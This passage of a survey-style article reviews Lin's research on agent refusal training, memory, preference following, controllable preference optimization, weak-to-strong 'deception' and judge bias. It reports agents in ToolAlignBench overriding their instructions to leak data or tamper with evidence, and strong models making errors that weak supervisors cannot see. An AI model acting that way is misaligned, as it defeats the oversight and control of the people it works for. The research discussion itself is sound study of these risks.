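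The first training stage, fine-tuning, taught the model to refuse but made it slightly worse at ordinary requests, a trade-off Lin has also studied in chat models. The second stage, DPO, raised performance on ordinary requests above its original level. DPO without fine-tuning left both refusal rates at zero, so the model had to learn how to refuse before DPO could refine its behaviour.

The gain on ordinary requests may be somewhat inflated. When both responses in a pair completed the task, Chen and colleagues marked ChatGPT's as better, and ChatGPT also judged which responses passed. Training a model to answer more like ChatGPT could therefore raise the pass rate without making the answers more useful. Chen, Lin and three others later published a paper on measuring how far language models favour their own answers when judging.

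The refusal rates have better support. Chen and colleagues made their own test cases in much the same way as the training data, but they also used two tests from other groups. On one, the final model refused every harmful tool result, while GPT-4 refused 40.7%. The final model also refused 87.1% of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, compared with 89.0% for GPT-4. On the other test, it answered directly in 98% of cases where it needed no tool, and GPT-4 did so in 28%. The final model's direct answers were less helpful, however, scoring 3.86 to GPT-4's 4.73, because a small model knows less. None of the tests used safe requests that merely look harmful, so they do little to measure how often the model would refuse without good reason.

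*AgentAlign* (2025) later pointed out that RapidAPI's services mostly retrieve data, so ToolAlign's requests are mostly for information. They hardly cover the risks posed by an agent that can delete files or send money. Treating harmlessness as refusal may also be too simple, because it does not address the trouble agents can cause by acting on their safety training. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave agents confidential documents that suggested wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for. Open models with safety training overrode their instructions up to 43.4% of the time, in some cases by leaking data or tampering with evidence.

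### Phones, memory and preferences

In 2025, Lin and 24 co-authors introduced AgentCPM-GUI, an agent with 8 billion parameters that is small enough to run on a phone. It operates phone apps through the screen, so it does not need an API for each service. They first trained it to recognise and locate items on a screen, then fine-tuned it on examples of people's tasks in Chinese and English apps. Finally, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The team reported promising results on five public tests and a new Chinese one, and released the model and code. Lin was the tenth author, and Liu and Maosong Sun also worked on the project.

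Lin had a more central part in *AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), as last and corresponding author. The paper returns to the memory module described in the 2023 survey. Designers usually fix in advance when an agent stores or retrieves something, for instance by having it write a summary after every page. *AtomMem* instead gives the agent four basic operations (create, read, update and delete) and lets it learn when to use them. If a later page changes a meeting time, the agent can overwrite the old time instead of keeping both. The version presented at EMNLP 2026, a major language-processing conference, adds summarising as an operation.

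The AtomMem agent learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for success at the task. On tests of long texts and web browsing, Lin and the other authors reported an average gain of 8.5 points over fixed memory routines and a gain of 2.1 points over an existing method that also learns to manage memory. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to manage memory at all, rather than from AtomMem's particular operations.

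APOLLO, a 2026 test by Zhi-Yuan Chen, Lin and three others, measures whether an agent can complete a request while respecting the user's preferences, a stricter standard of helpfulness than the H2A paper's. The agent must infer these preferences from past conversations, in which the user may have stated them or only shown them by choosing one option over another. For example, a user who has always picked aisle seats should not have to ask for one again. GPT-4o got 51.16% right, and Chen and colleagues improved models' results substantially by training them with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how well current agents follow preferences.

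## Work on alignment

Two lines of Lin's published work lead to alignment. The first is security research with Wenkai Yang, which began with defences such as RAP and after 2022 turned to backdoors and other weaknesses in chat models and agents. The second deals with the practical problem that training a chat model to improve one quality can make another worse. Both concerns appear in a 2024 paper, led by Yang, on whether a strong model may go wrong where a weaker supervisor can't notice.

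### Controllable preference optimization

Developers usually want a chat model to be helpful, honest and harmless. These goals conflict, most obviously when a user asks for help with something dangerous, so training that improves one can lower another. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Guo, Cui and colleagues argued in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (EMNLP 2024) that a model need not maximise every goal at once, and they trained one to aim for scores stated in the prompt. Lin and Zhiyuan Liu were the corresponding authors.

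The method, CPO, has two stages. In the first, fine-tuning, each prompt carries labels such as "Helpfulness: 5" that give the scores of the response, so the model learns what a response with those scores looks like. The second stage is a form of DPO in which the better response in each pair is the one with the higher total

R = Σ ωᵢgᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of goal i. If the prompt does not mention a goal, gᵢ is the response's score on it, pᵢ. If the prompt asks for a score of cᵢ, then gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ|, and the response loses points for missing the target in either direction. The weight λᵢ sets how much a miss costs.

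Suppose two responses both score 4 for honesty, but one scores 3 for helpfulness and the other 5. Without weights, their totals are 7 and 9 when the prompt doesn't request a particular score, so the second is better. If the prompt asks for a helpfulness of 3, the totals become 4 and 2, and the first is better.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on 114,000 examples in the first stage and 120,000 pairs in the second. Their data included a new collection of 3,000 harmful instructions, each with a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 10. All the models compared started from Mistral-7B and used the same alignment data.

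| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, asked for helpfulness | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, asked for honesty | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, asked for harmlessness | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The second row shows the alignment tax, since DPO nearly doubled the harmlessness score but lowered helpfulness. CPO scored best on each goal when the prompt asked for that goal. Guo and colleagues reported an overall average of 7.69 for CPO, but that combines the best score from each of its three rows. No single setting came close to 7.69, and the best one only tied with Curry-DPO, which trains on the goals one after another. The 7.69 is a fair estimate only if someone picks the right label for every prompt, and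 identifying the dangerous prompts is a large part of the safety problem.

A prompt can also carry several labels. In one example, the request was for ways to hide money from the police. The model listed some when helpfulness and honesty were set to 5, but when harmlessness was also set to 5, it discouraged the idea and suggested legal ways to protect wealth. A malicious user with access to the labels could leave out the harmlessness label. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this risk and advised developers to think carefully before giving users full access.

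*One Model for All* (2026) also presents a single model that users can steer between goals, such as safety and creativity. The paper calls this controllability and uses "alignment" only for training towards one fixed preference.

### Weak-to-strong generalization and deception

Most alignment methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, which will become harder if models surpass their judges in knowledge. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem using a small language model in place of the human judge. The small model labelled a set of examples, and the researchers trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model often outperformed the small one, but did worse than it would have with correct labels. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. One explanation is that the larger model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly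 learns from the labels how to use it.

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether this success could hide a safety problem. They started from the finding that a conflicting goal lowers performance on the original one, which they credited partly to Guo and colleagues. They called this loss the conflict tax and examined which questions it affected. A supervisor can notice errors on questions it understands, but not on questions that only the strong model can answer. They called errors on the latter questions weak-to-strong deception. They first posted the paper in June 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Lin was the corresponding author.

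They divided questions into four regions according to which model knows the answer. The table shows the order in which they thought a conflicting goal should cause errors.

| | Weak model knows | Weak model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | Third: the supervisor can see the error | Last: the supervisor can't see the error |
| **Strong model does not know** | Second: the supervisor can see the error | First: neither model is sure |

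The deception score is the share of the conflict tax that falls in the top right region. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues compared two versions of the strong model, one trained only on the weak model's labels and one also trained with a conflicting goal. For example, if the conflicting goal turns 200 right answers wrong, and 60 of them are on questions that only the strong model can answer, the score is 30%.

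Yang and colleagues treated any score above zero as a sign of deception, reasoning that no errors should fall in that region. This standard is very strict, because if the region held 30% of the answers that could turn wrong, errors scattered at random would also give a score of about 30%.

### The experiments

The main goal was harmlessness. Each example had a user's prompt, a harmless response and a harmful one, and the model had to prefer the harmless one. Yang and colleagues used three sets of 4,000 examples. They trained a weak and a strong model on the first set with correct labels. The weak model then labelled the second set, which they used to train another copy of the strong model, and they kept the third set for testing. They counted a model as knowing an answer if its confidence in the harmless response was at least 0.75 after training on correct labels.

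They introduced conflict in two ways. The explicit version added a term that rewarded the strong model whenever it preferred a harmful response during training, with half the weight of the main goal. The implicit version, which is closer to ordinary practice, added 4,000 examples that taught the model to be helpful.

The first experiments were on reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models from Meta, the larger with 6.7 billion parameters. In the second set of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained language models directly on the weak model's choices, mostly with SimPO, a method related to DPO. They added Mistral-7B and, in supplementary tests, LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters.

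Deception scores for reward models were all around 20% or higher, and some were above 50%, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Yang and colleagues also found deception by their definition with SimPO and DPO, and in a small test with honesty as the main goal.

The scores rose with the gap in capability between student and supervisor. A stronger student had a higher score under the same supervisor, and the same student had a lower score under a better supervisor. Tests on two LLaMA models of equal size but different capability suggested that capability mattered more than size. The pattern also held at confidence thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85.

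The deception score fell and accuracy improved somewhat when the weak model supervised a medium-sized one, which in turn supervised Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues suggested that the intermediate model could answer some questions that the weak one could not. Neither training only on the weak model's correct and confident labels nor giving its uncertain labels less weight helped much.

They ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. The general pattern is more reliable, since it appeared across many pairs of models.

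### Whether the score measures deception

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues wrote that strong models deceive their supervisors by "intentionally producing misaligned behaviors". The deception score can't establish intent, because it only records where errors fall. The tests also measured which of two ready-made responses a model preferred, rather than having it write its own.

The paper's own example suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the model was unsure of the right answer to begin with. In the example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The strong model trained on correct labels was 99% confident in the harmless response and the weak model only 43%, so the question counts as one that only the strong model gets right. The copy of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels was only 53% confident, and adding the conflicting goal reduced this to 30%. This is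 only one case, but it shows that such an error can still count as deception.

Such errors could arise without deception. The weak model's labels are least reliable on questions outside its knowledge, so a strong model trained on them will probably be less certain there too. A conflicting goal would then change those answers first. This is particularly likely in the explicit version of the conflict, where the extra reward applies only when the strong model already rates the harmful response higher.

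Yang and colleagues proposed instead that the strong model detects the limits of the weak model's knowledge. A reward model could do this from the weak model's confidence, which it receives during training, and other models might do it from the pattern of right and wrong labels. To test the second idea, they removed all wrong and uncertain labels. The deception remained, which counts against that idea and against the view that bad labels alone cause the errors. But the removal also left the strong model with no training on questions outside the weak model's knowledge, so it may have remained uncertain about them.

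The effect of the capability gap has a similar problem. A stronger model knows more, so the region that only it knows is larger and would contain more errors even if errors were random. Yang and colleagues raised this objection themselves. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, they found that the deception score grew faster than this region's share of all test questions, especially under explicit conflict, and concluded that stronger models were probably more prone to deceive.

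This answers only part of the objection. An answer can turn wrong only if it was right before, and a model is more likely to have been right on questions it knows well. The region's share of previously right answers would therefore be a better baseline, and it is probably larger than the region's share of all questions.

Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without a conflicting goal by comparing strong models trained on weak labels with strong models trained on correct ones. Many errors were again in cases that only the strong model could answer correctly. They acknowledged that this test could not fully separate deception from the effect of wrong labels, so they concentrated on conflicting goals.

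Another difficulty is that weak-to-strong generalization was itself unreliable with SimPO. Strong models did worse than their supervisors when the supervisors were the two smallest GPT-2 models, and results were mixed with better supervisors, so the more realistic experiments often showed little success that could have masked deception.

The experiments are good evidence that a conflicting goal can cause errors a weak supervisor would miss, which is a problem for oversight whatever the cause. They are much weaker evidence that strong models seek out areas where a weak supervisor would miss their errors.

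### Later work on weak supervision

Other researchers have interpreted the result in different ways. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the deception as strong models overfitting to weak models' faulty labels, which would not require any intent to deceive. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the deception as an established phenomenon when discussing the limits of its own method.

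Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) used a different measure in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They calculated the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong (less than 25% confident in the better response) while the weak model was unsure (between 25% and 75%). The electricity case would not count, since the strong model was 30% confident. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across eight combinations of training method and dataset, and was below 10% in six of them.

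It tended to be higher when the strong model's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Osooli and colleagues called their evidence exploratory because they had only eight settings, all using Llama models. They did not add a conflicting goal, so their study is not a replication of the 2024 experiments, but it suggests that the problem can be rare or common depending on the training.

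Lin also co-wrote two theoretical papers on weak supervision. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that a weak model's errors limit how well a strong model trained on its labels can perform. They also warned that too much training on those labels can make the strong model rely on them too heavily. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in the Findings of ACL 2025, proposed a remedy. Lin was the fourth of its five authors, and Yong Liu was the corresponding author.

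The remedy changes how training penalises the strong model for disagreeing with the weak one. The usual penalty is equivalent to the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the weak model gives each answer a probability wᵢ and the strong model gives it sᵢ, the two versions are

forward: Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/sᵢ)

reverse: Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ)

Suppose there are two possible answers and the weak model is 90% confident in one. If the strong model is 99% confident in the same answer, the forward penalty is about 0.14 and the reverse penalty 0.07. If the strong model is only 70% confident, the penalties are 0.12 and 0.15. The reverse version therefore penalizes the strong model less for being more confident than its supervisor, and pushes it harder to follow the supervisor's confident labels.

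Yao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a strong model trained this way beats its supervisor by at least the amount the two models disagree. The proof assumes, among other things, that the strong model's existing knowledge is good enough to produce the right answers, which they noted may not hold in practice. They tested the method with three sets of 4,000 examples, as in the deception paper, but ran each experiment three times. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 GPT-2 settings.

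Yao and colleagues measured accuracy but not the deception score, so it is unclear whether reverse KL reduces deception. It might help if the errors come from uncertainty, because it makes the strong model more decisive. But it could also strengthen the weak model's confident mistakes, a risk they acknowledged.

### Bias in model judges

Many of these studies, including CPO and the tool-use work, relied on a language model to grade answers. Such a judge may favour its own answers. Researchers usually test for this bias by measuring how often a judge prefers its own answers to another model's, but a good model may prefer its own simply because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by subtracting the rate at which three other models preferred the same answers, and called the difference the DBG score. Lin was the last author and a corresponding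 author of the paper, which appeared at EMNLP 2025.

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The three outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so its DBG score was −2.2 points, which indicated no favouritism. Small models were much more biased. Against the same Llama model, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1.

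The measure's accuracy depends on the outside judges. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, and their overall preference rate differed from the humans' by three points. The large scores are convincing, but a score of two or three points could reflect an error in the baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced the method as part of a wider check on tests of self-preference and found that the three outside judges mostly agreed with each other.

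### Views on record

The clearest statement about AI safety in Lin's papers is in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. Yang and colleagues wrote that keeping super-intelligence under human control "is the highest principle in AI development". They pointed to science fiction films, including *The Matrix*, as a reason to worry about AI that deceives people, and called for more research on whether human supervision of stronger models can be trusted. The paper has eight authors, so the quoted wording may not be Lin's own, but Lin is responsible for it as corresponding author.

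Lin's 2026 papers on related training methods are mostly about making models more capable. Lin and eight others adapted DPO to LLaDA, the model that fills in masked words, and reported gains in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Lin also worked with Wenkai Yang, Shiqi Shen and Guangyao Shen, three co-authors from the deception paper, on CURE, which trains a model to criticise its own solutions and try again without outside feedback.
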